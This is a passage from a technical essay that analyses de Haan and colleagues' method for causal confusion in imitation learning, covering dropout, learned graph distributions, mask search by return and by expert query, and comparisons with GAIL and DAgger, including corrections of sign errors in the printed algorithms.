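Dropout can even create a dependence that ordinary cloning would have avoided. Suppose the nuisance input also has variance 1 but has a correlation of only 0.9 with the cause. Given enough data, ordinary linear regression puts a weight of 1 on the cause and 0 on the nuisance input, because the cause alone predicts the action perfectly. With dropout at 0.5, the best weights are about 0.37 for the cause and 0.28 for the nuisance input.

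In the linear case, dropout has the effect of a penalty on squared weights, known as ridge or L2 regularization. Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024) trace this result to Srivastava and colleagues but caution that it applies to the loss averaged over the dropout noise. In experiments, injecting the noise during gradient descent has had a further regularizing effect that the penalty does not capture. A deep network may therefore behave differently from the linear policy. But randomly removing inputs gives the learner no information about which of two correlated inputs the expert was using.

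Splitting the weight evenly between the cause and the nuisance input should still make a clone act better if it would otherwise have relied entirely on the nuisance input. This fits the results on MountainCar and Hopper, where dropout raised returns, but by much less than searching for the right mask did.

Dropout gives a different result when someone already suspects a particular input and drops only that one. If dropout applies only to x₂ in the first example, the loss becomes (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₂². Its only minimum is w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0, which is the correct policy. Researchers have used selective dropout in driving, where they hide only the car's past motion. It works in the example because a person supplied the information the learner lacked, which is that the expert does not respond to x₂.

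### The same example with a mask

For the graph-parameterized policy, the mask (1, 0) means that only x₁ is a cause. The mask removes x₂ from the training examples it is applied to, so the loss on them is (1 − w₁)², which is zero at w₁ = 1. Training therefore gives x₁ its full weight, and the policy's action stays correct even if x₂ later takes different values. No rescaling is necessary, and the MountainCar code does none.

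To produce this result, the network needs hidden layers with a nonlinearity, such as those in the experiments, so that the appended mask can change how strongly it responds to x₁. A purely linear network has to use the same weight for x₁ whether or not x₂ is visible, and the mask can only add a constant to its output. The best compromise is w₁ = w₂ = 2/3, so the policy for the cause alone would still respond too weakly.

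The policy for the mask (0, 1) likewise gives the nuisance input its full weight and fits the demonstrations equally well. The method separates the two explanations that dropout blended together, but it still provides no evidence about which one is right.

De Haan and colleagues compare their method with a dropout baseline that trains the same network in the same way but acts with a mask of all ones. They regard this as equivalent to dropout regularization, but it differs from ordinary dropout because the network also receives the mask as input. In MountainCar, one training example in eight has all three inputs visible, and the mask identifies those examples. A flexible network could learn an ordinary clone for that case, including its dependence on the previous action, and any benefit of dropout would have to come from parameters shared across masks. With 30 inputs, the mask of all ones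 is so rare that the network would almost certainly never train on it. The baseline's results are therefore only a rough guide to how well ordinary feature dropout would do.

### Masks that never come up in training

Under uniform sampling with n inputs, any given mask has probability 2⁻ⁿ. That is one in eight for MountainCar and about one in 1.07 billion for Pong, which uses 30 inputs. Even ten million training examples for Pong would have less than a 1 percent chance of including the correct mask. The policy for the correct graph, as for nearly every other graph, therefore depends on how well the network generalizes from the masks it was trained on.

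Any pattern of visible and hidden values across five inputs appears in one of every 32 training examples on average, regardless of which of the other 25 inputs are hidden. If five inputs carry most of the information about the expert's action, the network trains on many examples of every such pattern.

The number of visible inputs is a bigger concern. If each of 30 inputs is kept with probability one half, about 96 percent of masks keep between 10 and 20 inputs, and only about 1.6 in 10,000 keep five or fewer. If the expert uses five of the 30, the correct policy receives far fewer inputs than the network did in almost every training example.

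DeepNADE's training also relies on random sampling, because the average over all pixel orders has too many terms to compute, as *Enhancing Neural Autoregressive Distribution Estimators for Image Reconstruction* (2025) notes. But it avoids this imbalance by first choosing how many pixels to reveal, with every number equally likely, and then choosing which ones. With 30 inputs, about a fifth of the masks would reveal five or fewer. The same change would be easy to make in imitation learning and seems worth trying when the expert probably uses few inputs.

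Poor generalization would also mislead the search that follows, because a low return from a run could mean either that the mask is wrong or that the network is poorly trained for the right mask. The network evidently generalized well enough in at least Pong and UpNDown, where the search found masks whose policies did about as well as clones trained without the added display.

### Learning which graphs to sample

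With uniform sampling, the policy trains as much on implausible graphs as on plausible ones. De Haan and colleagues also developed a version, called variational causal discovery, that learns a probability distribution over graphs from the demonstrations and trains mostly on graphs that fit them well. The goal is the posterior distribution, which is the probability of each graph given the demonstrations. Computing it exactly is intractable, so the method adjusts a simpler distribution q(G) to match the posterior as closely as possible.

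To let q express beliefs such as "the expert uses either the road or the light, but not both", the method first draws a latent variable U, a random number or vector from a standard normal distribution. A small network then converts U into a probability for each arrow. Positive values of U could make the road arrow nearly certain and the light arrow nearly impossible, and negative values could do the reverse. The arrows are independent once U is known, but correlated overall. The simplest choice for q would be to sample each arrow independently with its own fixed probability, but this can't express such a belief. If each probability were 1/2, for example, half the samples would include both arrows or neither.

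Training maximizes the sum of three terms, which together form the evidence lower bound of variational inference:

- the log-likelihood of the expert's actions under the policy for the sampled graph, computed by the same network f_φ([X ⊙ G, G]);
- the log of a prior probability p(G), which states a preference among graphs before seeing the data;
- the entropy H(G), which is larger when q spreads its probability over more graphs.

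The entropy term keeps q from collapsing onto the single graph that fits best. Computing it directly would require adding up the contributions of all values of U, so the method splits it into two parts,

H(G) = H(G | U) + I(U; G).

The first part measures how varied the graphs are for a given U, and is easy to compute because the arrows are independent once U is fixed. The second is the mutual information between U and G. To estimate it, the method trains another network, b, to recover U from the sampled graph. If b recovers U accurately, different values of U must be producing different graphs. The average of log b(U | G) is, up to a constant, a lower bound on the mutual information, and training maximizes this bound instead of the true value.

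Gradient descent adjusts an arrow's probability according to how a small change in it would affect the loss, but a sampled arrow is either 0 or 1 and does not change smoothly with the probability. The Gumbel-softmax trick replaces the sampled value with a number between 0 and 1 that depends smoothly on the probability and on random noise. A temperature setting controls how close this number usually is to 0 or 1. The policy network does not need the trick and trains by ordinary backpropagation.

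### The sign of the prior

De Haan and colleagues describe p(G) as a sparsity prior, meaning that it favors graphs with fewer causes. A policy that sees every input can imitate any policy that sees fewer, so the likelihood alone gives little reason to leave an input out. But the formula they print,

p(G) ∝ exp Σₖ [Gₖ = 1],

does the opposite. The sum counts the causes, so every additional cause multiplies the prior probability by e, or about 2.7. A preference for fewer causes needs a minus sign in front of the sum.

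The released code does not show which version the experiments used, because it covers only uniform sampling on MountainCar. The 2018 workshop version by de Haan and colleagues offers indirect evidence, because it reports the distribution the method learned over the eight MountainCar graphs. With a uniform prior, the most probable graph was 111, in which all three inputs are causes, and the true graph, 110, came second. With the sparsity prior, 110 came first. The printed formula would have made 111 even more probable, so the experiment almost certainly used a prior that favored fewer causes, and the missing minus sign is probably a misprint.

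Even with the right sign, a sparsity prior scores graphs only by how many inputs they keep. It succeeded in MountainCar because the expert needs both position and velocity, and apparently no other pair of inputs fits the demonstrations as well. In the example with two identical inputs, "cause only" and "nuisance only" have the same likelihood and the same number of arrows, so they remain tied. The driving example is worse, since a method that prefers graphs with one arrow could well choose the light, because following it fits the recordings slightly better than an imperfect reading of the road does.

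### How much the learned distribution helped

In the workshop experiments on MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues tested the candidate graphs one at a time by running their policies. In random order, they needed about four runs on average to find the correct graph. Following the learned distribution without the sparsity prior took two, and with the prior, the correct graph ranked first before any run. The saving is small because there are only eight graphs to try.

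Hopper has 16,384 graphs, so a good starting distribution could save much more there. The true graph ranked 743rd, within the top 5 percent, but the most probable graphs all included traces of the previous action. The workshop paper also found that the variational method did no better than training the graph-parameterized policy first and then ranking the graphs by their training error.

In the 2019 experiments, starting the search from the learned distribution helped on MountainCar only in the first few episodes or queries, after which uniform sampling caught up. On Hopper it made little or no difference. De Haan and colleagues similarly conclude that how the mixture of policies is trained matters relatively little, and they attribute the performance mainly to the interventions that follow.

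The workshop paper predicted larger gains for problems with more inputs, where training on every graph is impossible. That prediction is largely untested because the variational version became hard to train as the number of inputs grew, and de Haan and colleagues left it out of the Atari experiments.

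## Choosing the inputs by running the policy and measuring its return

The graph-parameterized network contains a policy for every mask, and the most direct way to compare these policies is to run them. In the driving example, the policy whose only input is the brake light fits the recordings well but never starts to brake, so one drive past a pedestrian would be enough to reject it. De Haan and colleagues' search procedure runs the policy under one mask at a time and scores each run, or intervention episode, by its return, the sum of the rewards over the episode.

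The mask affects how the policy acts, and so what it observes next, even though nobody sets the brake light directly. A policy that relies on the wrong input soon reaches situations that are missing from the recordings, and its mistakes there lower the return.

### The search loop

With 30 inputs there are about a billion masks, far too many to try in turn. De Haan and colleagues therefore assume that making an input visible changes the return by a fixed amount, whatever else is visible. The score of a mask is then

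Q(G) = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ + b,

where wₖ is the contribution of input k and b is the score of a policy that sees nothing. They call this score a linear energy, although in physics a low energy goes with a high probability and here a high score does. Their Algorithm 2 estimates the weights as it goes:

1. Set all the weights to zero.
2. Draw a mask G at random, with probability proportional to exp(Q(G)/τ). The temperature τ controls how strongly the draw favors high-scoring masks.
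3. Run the policy π_G for one episode and store the mask with its return.
4. Refit the weights and b to all the stored pairs by linear regression.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for N episodes, then return the mask with the highest score.

Because the score is a sum, the best mask keeps every input with a positive weight and drops the others, so the last step doesn't require comparing all 2ⁿ masks. The policy network does not change during the search.

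The MountainCar code released by de Haan and colleagues runs 20 episodes by default, with τ = 10. Its first two masks are always uniformly random, because a single return gives no information about the weights and the regression assigns all of that return to b. After the search, the code runs the chosen mask for another 20 episodes to evaluate it.

### A worked example

In MountainCar, each step costs one point until the car reaches the top of the hill, and the episode ends after at most 200 steps. Suppose that the search has tried four masks, with these invented returns:

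| Position | Velocity | Previous action | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −130 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −170 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −150 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −180 |

The first two rows differ only in the previous action, so its weight is −170 − (−130) = −40. Comparing the first row with the third gives position a weight of 20, and comparing it with the fourth gives velocity a weight of 50. The intercept must then be −200 to fit the first row. The fitted score is w = (20, 50, −40) with b = −200, so the search keeps position and velocity and drops the previous action.

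The linear score also predicts returns for the four masks that the search hasn't run. For the previous action alone it predicts −240, which is impossible because the worst return in this task is −200. The score is only an approximation, but it needs to be accurate enough to get the signs of the weights right.

### From the score to a probability for each input

Substituting the linear score into the sampling rule gives

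p(G) ∝ exp(b/τ) · exp(w₁G₁/τ) · … · exp(wₙGₙ/τ).

The first factor is the same for every mask and cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Each remaining factor involves only one input, so the inputs are independent. The factor for input k is exp(wₖ/τ) if the input is visible and 1 if it is hidden, and therefore

p(Gₖ = 1) = exp(wₖ/τ) / (1 + exp(wₖ/τ)) = σ(wₖ/τ),

where σ is the sigmoid function. Drawing a mask thus takes n flips of biased coins, known as independent Bernoulli variables.

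In the worked example with τ = 20, the inclusion probabilities are σ(1) = 0.73 for position, σ(2.5) = 0.92 for velocity and σ(−2) = 0.12 for the previous action. The next episode would use the mask 110 about 60 percent of the time and a different mask otherwise. With τ = 1, which is in effect what Algorithm 2 uses as printed, it would use 110 practically every time, so exploration would end after four episodes even if one of the four returns had been a fluke.

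De Haan and colleagues justify the independence assumption by noting that the search ends with a single mask, and that a distribution that includes each input independently can represent any single mask. This is true, but the additive score also determines which mask is selected, so the assumption can lead the search to a worse one.

### The link to soft Q-learning

The sampling rule is also the solution to an optimization problem. Among all distributions π over masks, it maximizes

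E_π[Q(G)] + τH(π),

where H is again the entropy. The first term favors masks with high returns and the second favors continued exploration. (The appendix of the 2019 paper prints a minimum at this point, but the derivation requires a maximum.)

*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) introduced soft Q-learning to find such maximum-entropy policies in continuous domains. In general, Q has to predict all the reward that follows an action, including the effects of later decisions. The mask search makes only one decision per episode, the choice of mask, and its reward is the whole return, so Q(G) is the expected return of mask G, which ordinary regression can estimate. Old episodes also remain useful after the weights change, because a mask's return doesn't depend on how likely the search was to draw it.

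De Haan and colleagues also give the procedure a Bayesian interpretation, in which the likelihood of a graph is proportional to exp(R_G), where R_G is its return. Under this interpretation, the 20-point difference in return between the masks 110 and 010 would make 110 about 485 million times as likely, which seems too extreme for a degree of belief about which inputs the expert used. Return measures how well a policy performs the task, so it is evidence about the expert's inputs only to the extent that using the same inputs as the expert leads to the best performance.

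### How many episodes the search needs

The linear score has n + 1 unknowns (the n weights and b), and each episode provides one equation, so the search would need at least n + 1 episodes even if returns had no noise.

| Task | Inputs | Possible masks | Minimum episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Hopper | 14 | 16,384 | 15 |
| Pong, Enduro | 30 | about 1.07 billion | 31 |
| UpNDown | 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 51 |

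The masks must also vary enough to separate the inputs' weights. If position and velocity were always visible together or hidden together, we could estimate only the sum of their weights from the returns.

In MountainCar, the linear score does not reduce the number of runs, since trying the masks one by one in random order also takes about four. It does reduce the number when there are more inputs. In the workshop experiments on Hopper, de Haan and colleagues found that only the search with the linear score succeeded.

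Real returns are noisy, because the starting state varies and the score is only approximate. Suppose that returns scatter around the linear score with standard deviation s, and that the search draws N masks uniformly. The standard error of each weight is then roughly 2s/√N, as long as N is well above n + 1. A weight has to be at least twice its standard error for its sign to be reasonably certain, so

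N ≥ 16s²/w².

With s = 20, a weight of 20 requires about 16 episodes and a weight of 10 about 64. Small effects require many episodes, but leaving out an input with a small effect lowers the return only slightly.

The released code uses ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and so can produce an estimate before there are n + 1 episodes. In the worked example, the penalty changes the weights from (20, 50, −40) to (−1, 14, −9), which would make the search wrongly drop position. Running each of the four masks twice, with the same returns, gives about (1.1, 21.1, −14.4), which is just enough to keep position. The penalty matters less as data accumulate, but four episodes are too few in this example, even without noise.

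### Inputs that help only in combination

An additive score can't represent the value of two inputs that are useful only together. Suppose a car approaches a junction where each lane has its own traffic light. One input gives the color of a light and another gives the lane it applies to. Suppose also that the policy's return is 50 with neither input or with the lane alone, and 70 with both. With the color alone, the return drops to 20 because the car obeys lights meant for other lanes.

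Fitting the linear score to one episode of each mask gives

- a weight of −5 for the color, which averages 45 when visible and 50 when hidden;
- a weight of 25 for the lane, which averages 60 when visible and 35 when hidden.

The search therefore keeps the lane and drops the color. It predicts a return of 62.5 for this mask and 57.5 for the mask that keeps both inputs, but the stored returns are 50 and 70, respectively. Running more episodes of the same four masks in equal numbers would not help, because the error comes from the form of the score.

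Needing both inputs is not enough to cause this failure. If the color alone had also scored 50, both weights would be 10 and the search would correctly keep both. Even then, the benefit becomes harder to detect as the number of inputs it depends on grows. When a gain requires m inputs to all be visible, uniform sampling gives each input a weight equal to the gain divided by 2^(m−1), so a gain of 160 points that depends on five inputs would give each a weight of only 10.

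One remedy is to add a term for every pair of inputs. That raises the number of unknowns from 15 to 106 in Hopper and from 31 to 466 in Pong, and estimating them would take more runs, which would be difficult on a robot but possible in a simulator. A safeguard that needs fewer runs is to retest the masks with the best measured returns alongside the mask with the best linear score.

### Results on MountainCar and Hopper

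De Haan and colleagues measured the return of the currently preferred mask after each episode of the search. In both tasks, after tens of episodes, this return approached that of a clone trained without the previous action. The plotted searches cover 25 episodes for MountainCar and 100 for Hopper. The researchers also checked the final masks and found that they kept the true causes and left out the previous action.

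The Hopper result also gives some support to the additive assumption. If the robot could hop only when all 11 state readings were visible, each reading's weight under uniform sampling would be about a thousandth of the full gain, which a hundred noisy episodes could hardly detect. Individual readings must therefore have made some difference on their own.

In both tasks, the search also did much better than the dropout baseline, which is trained the same way but skips the choice of a mask.

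### Results on Atari games

For Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, the inputs are the coordinates that a variational autoencoder (VAE) produces for each frame. Compression alone lowers the score, so the target should be the score of a clone that uses the same kind of encoding but trains on frames without the added display of the previous action. De Haan and colleagues report that the search matched this target in Pong and UpNDown and improved on the confounded clone in Enduro. Dropout helped only in UpNDown.

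The plotted Atari searches extend to 2,000 episodes per game. An earlier run, with 30 coordinates in every game, gave these scores after 1,000 episodes:

| Policy, using the VAE encoding | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone without the added display | 12.3 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
| Clone with the added display | −4.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| Dropout | −8.3 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Mask search | 11.6 | 32.4 | 66.3 |

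The Enduro and UpNDown scores are far below ordinary game scores, presumably because the researchers rescaled the rewards, so scores can be compared only within a column. In Pong the search recovered nearly all the loss, and in Enduro about half. In UpNDown it did better than the clone that never saw the added display. This can happen because the search selects for good play, and hiding a badly encoded coordinate may improve play even if the expert used its information. The scores are also for the best models found, so luck may have contributed.

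A thousand episodes is over 30 times the minimum for a linear score with 30 inputs, whereas the search in Hopper needed only a few times its minimum. Noisier returns and inputs that work in combination could both explain the difference. The search still takes far fewer episodes than trying every mask, but in these games it takes many more than "a few trials". *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) later applied the same kind of search to the image features of a robot policy.

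### The comparison with GAIL

De Haan and colleagues also compared the search with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which does not choose among inputs. GAIL trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's, and uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to make the two harder to tell apart. It learns from demonstrations and from running the policy in the environment, without access to the true reward.

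On Hopper, GAIL took about 1,500 episodes to match the return that the mask search reached in tens of episodes. But GAIL's learning curves with and without the previous action as an input did not differ significantly, so it appears to resist causal confusion. A referee for de Haan and colleagues suggested that this is because a policy that relies on the wrong input ends up in different states from the expert, and the discriminator can detect the difference.

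GAIL did no better than chance on the Atari games, and the researchers left it out of the MountainCar comparison because standard implementations don't support tasks where the policy picks from a fixed set of moves. The episode comparison therefore covers only Hopper.

It also makes the search look better than a comparison with a more efficient adversarial method might. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), which introduced GAIL, acknowledges that the method doesn't use environment runs very efficiently, and needed about as many as training the experts by reinforcement learning did. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, cut the environment interaction that adversarial imitation needs by an average factor of 10. If that factor applied here, GAIL would need 150 episodes instead of 1,500.

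Some later methods need even less interaction. *Imitation with Neural Density Models* (2020) reports that GAIL needed 8.9 million steps to reach expert level on the ordinary Hopper task, while ValueDICE, a method designed to minimize interaction, needed about 8,300. That is roughly eight episodes of 1,000 steps, or more if the robot often falls early. The test did not include the previous action as an input, so it doesn't show whether ValueDICE would resist causal confusion as GAIL does. But it undercuts any general claim that matching the expert's behavior takes thousands of episodes.

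### Why not use reinforcement learning?

A learner that can run policies and measure their returns could instead use reinforcement learning to improve the policy directly. This objection is natural because the experts in these experiments were trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks. De Haan and colleagues reply that their search needs few runs and only the total reward for each completed run, not a reward at every step.

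Some reinforcement learning methods also work from totals alone, so the first part of the reply does not distinguish the search from reinforcement learning. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) describes one such method, which makes small random changes to a policy's parameters, runs the changed policies, and moves the parameters towards the changes that produced higher returns.

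The number of runs is a better argument for mask search. On Hopper, the best version of random search needed an average of 1,973 episodes to reach a return of 3,120. TRPO, the reinforcement learning method that trained the Hopper expert in the 2019 experiments, needed about 10,000. These figures overstate mask search's advantage, because 3,120 is about twice the returns in the mask-search experiments, and a lower target would take fewer episodes. But the random search figure is for the best settings tested and excludes the episodes used to find them. It seems plausible that mask search needs tens of episodes and these methods need many hundreds.

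The mask search is more efficient mainly because it uses demonstrations. Random search used a linear policy, which has only 33 weights for Hopper's 11 readings and three motor commands, not many more than the 15 unknowns in the mask search. But random search has to learn to hop from scratch, whereas each mask comes with a policy already trained to imitate an expert, and the mask search only has to choose among these policies.

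This also means the search can't produce a policy better than the best one in the network. Reinforcement learning can keep improving and may overtake the expert, so it would usually be the better choice with a fast simulator and a reliable reward. The search makes more sense when only a few runs are practical and good demonstrations already exist. De Haan and colleagues did not compare it with reinforcement learning that starts from the confounded clone, which would be a harder baseline to beat because it also benefits from the demonstrations.

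Because this method needs only a total for each run, the return is easier to obtain outside a simulator, where there may be no reward function. A person could watch each run and mark it as a success or a failure, though such coarse scores carry less information. If about half the runs succeed, the standard deviation is 0.5, and by the formula above, detecting an input that changes the success rate by 20 percentage points would take about 100 runs.

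### The risk of running bad masks

The search learns partly by running policies that perform badly. At the start, each input is visible with probability one half, so the mask would hide the road in half of the first drives in the driving example. In Hopper, the chance that the first mask keeps all 11 state readings is 1 in 2,048. Repeated falls do no damage in simulation, but they may break a real robot.

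De Haan and colleagues motivate the return-based search with the example of driving, where it may be impossible to put a human expert into the dangerous situations that a half-trained policy reaches. Their method doesn't require the expert to be in those situations, but the car still enters them with the policy in control. Another referee of their paper asked whether it is safe to run the learner's policy in the real world just to collect rewards.

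As a precaution, a researcher could discard masks whose policies predict the expert's actions poorly on the recordings. This would remove the policy that receives neither the road nor the light as input, but keep the policy that relies on the light. That policy agrees with the driver in 98 percent of recorded frames and is the most likely to hit a pedestrian. Screening on recordings fails for the same reason that held-out accuracy fails to expose causal confusion.

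A lower temperature reduces the number of bad runs once the search has some evidence. In the worked example, lowering τ from 20 to 10 cuts the share of episodes that use masks other than 110 from 40 percent to 14 percent. But it also makes the search more likely to settle on an early mistake, and it doesn't help in the first few episodes, when the weights are still close to zero. For those episodes, an operator needs a simulator, a closed track or a safety driver who can take over. If the driver takes over, the operator can still use the run by recording it as a low return.

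## Choosing the inputs by querying the expert

If the expert is still available, the learner can search for the right mask without measuring returns. It asks what the expert would do in a few well-chosen states and keeps the mask whose policy best predicts the answers. In the driving example, if the driver is shown a pedestrian ahead and a dark brake light and answers "brake", that single answer is strong evidence against the policy that relies on the light.

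### Algorithm 1

De Haan and colleagues search the same graph-parameterized network with their Algorithm 1, which has six steps:

1. Run the network with masks drawn uniformly at random, one per episode, and save the states it reaches.
2. Give each state a disagreement score, which measures how much the masked policies differ there.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in the states with the highest scores.
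4. Draw a mask and compute the average loss of its policy on the expert's answers.
5. Refit the linear score from the return-based search to all the masks tried so far. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for N rounds.
6. Return the mask with the highest score.

One set of expert answers can score every mask, whereas the return-based search has to run an episode for each mask it tries. In the workshop version, de Haan and colleagues note that only computing power limits how many masks one can evaluate this way. For Hopper, scoring all 16,384 masks on 140 answers takes about 2.3 million passes through a small network, which is a modest amount of computation. Scoring every mask also removes the need for the linear score, which can go wrong when inputs help only in combination.

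Step 1 still puts half-trained policies in control, so the risk of bad runs remains. The recordings can't replace these runs, because they already include the expert's action in every frame and have few frames in which the road and the light conflict. But the expert doesn't have to be present during the runs. Spencer and colleagues object that querying a person online requires quick, demanding control decisions whose effects the person never feels. Answering questions about saved states removes the time pressure, although judging a saved frame still differs from driving.

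### The disagreement score

For a state X, the score is

D(X) = E_G[KL(π_G(X) ‖ π_mix(X))],

where π_mix(X) is the average of the masked policies' action probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when the two are equal.

Suppose there are just two policies, and a pedestrian is ahead with the brake light off. The policy that uses the road brakes with probability 0.95, and the one that uses the light brakes with probability 0.05. The mixture brakes with probability 0.5. Each policy is equally far from it, so

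D = 0.95 ln(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.5) ≈ 0.610 − 0.115 ≈ 0.49 nats.

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and 0.49 nats is about 0.71 bits. Two policies can score at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, when each is certain of a different action.

If we assume that the expert acts like one of the policies and that each is equally likely, the score is also the mutual information between the mask and the answer. This is the average amount by which an answer reduces our uncertainty about the mask. If the expert brakes, the odds move from even to 19 to 1 in favor of the road. A second, independent answer of the same kind would make them 361 to 1.

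When both policies brake with probability 0.95, the score is 0 and the odds stay even whatever the expert does. The score is also 0 when both brake with probability 0.5. Each policy's action is then very uncertain, but the expert's answer wouldn't help to choose between the policies.

With all four masks from the driving example, the scores are as follows. The middle columns give each policy's probability of braking.

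| Situation | Neither input | Road only | Light only | Both | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard, light off | 0.2 | 1 | 0.0125 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Clear road, light on | 0.2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Hazard, light on | 0.2 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Clear road, light off | 0.2 | 0 | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.07 |

The two situations in which the road and the light conflict score highest. They make up only 20 of the 1,000 recorded frames, but a car that follows the light encounters the first situation every time it approaches a pedestrian.

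The third score is also fairly high, even though the road and the light agree there, and it comes almost entirely from the policy whose mask hides every input. With 30 inputs, many random masks hide something important, so much of the disagreement may come from obviously poor policies rather than from the choice between a good mask and one that also keeps a nuisance input. The highest-scoring states may also be consecutive frames from one episode, so twenty answers could carry little more information than one. Both problems are easy to reduce, for example by leaving out masks that fit the recordings badly and by spacing the queries apart.

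### The sign in the printed algorithm

Algorithm 1 contains an error. Step 4 stores a loss, which is low for a good policy, but step 6 returns the mask with the highest score.

Suppose the driver answers one question about each of the two conflicting situations, braking for the hazard and not braking on the clear road. The average cross-entropy losses are 0.92 with neither input, 0 with only the road, 3.69 with only the light, and 0 with both. Fitting the linear score to these losses gives the road a weight of −2.30 and the light a weight of +1.39. As written, the algorithm keeps inputs with positive weights, so it returns the mask with only the light, which has the highest loss of the four. Fitting the score to the negative loss reverses both signs and returns the mask with only the road.

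The code that de Haan and colleagues released doesn't include expert queries, so it can't show which version they ran. Anyone who adapts its return-based search has to negate the loss first. The workshop text has the same error, with mean squared error as the regression target. The experiments recovered the right masks, so the error is presumably only in the write-up.

### Why DAgger needs more labels

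DAgger also queries the expert about states that the learner reached, but it queries every one of them and retrains the policy on the growing data set. Ross and colleagues also let the expert share control in the early rounds, because the first policies make many mistakes, which wastes labels on states that a better policy would never visit.

DAgger uses the expert's answers to learn what to do, while the mask search uses them only to choose among policies it has already trained, which takes far less information. MountainCar has eight masks, so identifying one takes three bits. An answer that names one of three moves can supply up to 1.58 bits, so two ideal answers would be enough. Identifying one of Hopper's 16,384 masks takes 14 bits. Real answers provide less information than ideal ones, but the number of bits needed grows with the number of inputs rather than with the number of states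 in which the policy has to act correctly.

The earlier driving example shows the same difference. Following the light gave 20 errors in 1,000 recorded frames, and an imperfect reading of the road gave 30. If the expert labels k more frames in which the two conflict, the totals become 20 + k and about 30 + 0.03k, so eleven such frames are enough for reading the road to have fewer total errors. But this works only because there are two fixed rules to choose from. A flexible network under DAgger could fit the eleven frames as exceptions and go on following the light everywhere else. It needs enough conflicting frames, in enough different situations, that fitting them as exceptions is harder than using the road.

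DAgger's extra labels can, however, correct mistakes that all the masked policies share. If every masked policy chooses the same wrong action in some state, the disagreement score there is zero, so the search never queries the expert about that state. DAgger would query the expert there and learn the right action.

### Results on MountainCar and Hopper

De Haan and colleagues report that the query-based search found the true causes in both tasks, improved on the confounded clone within a few queries, and got higher reward than either dropout or DAgger with the same number of queries. The workshop plots cover up to about 18 queries for MountainCar and 140 for Hopper.

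With enough labels, DAgger does approach the return of a clone trained without the previous action, but it needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. The saving in queries is therefore at least tenfold on MountainCar and probably around a hundredfold on Hopper. Hundreds of labels on MountainCar amount to only a few fully labeled episodes, which may be a small burden when the expert is a program, as it was here. Tens of thousands of labels would be a serious burden for a person.

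The comparison counts only expert labels, not the episodes the mask search needs to collect its candidate states. The baseline was plain DAgger, which doesn't use disagreement to choose which states to ask the expert about, so some of the saving may come from better questions rather than from the masks. A version of DAgger that labeled only the states with the highest disagreement would help separate the two effects.

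Queries gave somewhat lower final returns than the return-based search and closed only part of the gap to the clone trained without the previous action. On Hopper, generative adversarial imitation learning also outperformed the query-based search after about 1,500 episodes. MountainCar was tested with and without rotated inputs. Without rotation, 20 queries gave a return of −140 and 30 episodes gave −137.

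The difference in return is a little puzzling, because if both searches choose the same mask in the same network, they end up with the same policy. The query-based search may have found the right mask in most runs but not all, which would lower its average. The three-point difference in the smaller test could also be noise.

### Why expert queries failed on Atari

De Haan and colleagues found expert queries ineffective on Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, although the return-based search improved on the confounded clone in all three games. They give no scores for the expert-query attempts, but explain the failure by saying that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. In the workshop version, they had already suggested this as the reason for the lower returns on the simpler tasks, since two quite different policies may both be optimal.

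This could happen in Pong. While the ball is moving away, the paddle can take many routes back into position, and a policy can take a different one from the expert without losing a point. A mistake just before the ball arrives loses a point. The average loss counts both disagreements equally. Suppose the policy with one mask differs from the expert in ten of 100 queried frames, all harmlessly, and the policy with another mask differs in only two, each of which loses a point. The search would choose the second mask. Selecting states by disagreement doesn't prevent this, because the score measures how much the policies differ, not how much the difference matters.

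*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives a more extreme example, in which a car drives near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert is very easy to imitate because it just steers straight ahead. A learner rewarded only for agreeing with the expert may therefore learn to drive off the cliff. The paper's method, AggreVaTe, replaces the expert's label with a measured cost. The learner acts until a random moment and tries one action, then the expert takes over and finishes the run. The total cost from that moment on measures how bad the action was.

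One could score masks in the same way, by how well the expert does after the actions they produce rather than by how often those actions match the expert's. Each query would then take the rest of an episode instead of a single answer. Ross and Bagnell also point out that, with this kind of scoring, an action can look good only because the expert can handle what follows. In their example, the learner copies the expert onto a narrow cliff road that the expert can drive and the learner can't. The Atari clones were much weaker than their experts, so this could easily happen there.

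The proxy explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The search is supposed to find the inputs that the expert used, and for that purpose the expert's own answers should be better evidence than the score of a game. If the answers did identify the right inputs, the resulting policy should have left out the display of the previous action and played better than the confounded clone, even if it wasn't the best mask available. At least three other problems could have contributed:

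- **Unrepresentative states.** With random masks the policies play badly, so the candidate states come mostly from bad play. Algorithm 1 collects them only once, whereas DAgger collects new ones as the policy improves.
- **Errors in the image encoding.** The encoder trained on frames from expert and random play. The masked policies may reach screens that it encodes poorly. The expert answers according to the real screen, so no mask can agree well there.
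- **Poorly trained policies.** High disagreement may reflect unreliable outputs for masks that never came up in training.

The first two problems matter less in MountainCar and Hopper, where the inputs are exact readings and there is no encoder. The third also affects the return-based search, which still succeeded in these games, so it can't be the whole explanation either. Inspecting the masks that the queries selected would be a useful test. If the masks left out the coordinates that carry the previous action and the policies still played badly, the proxy explanation would gain support. If the masks kept those coordinates, the search failed to identify the inputs.

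### The covariate-shift critique

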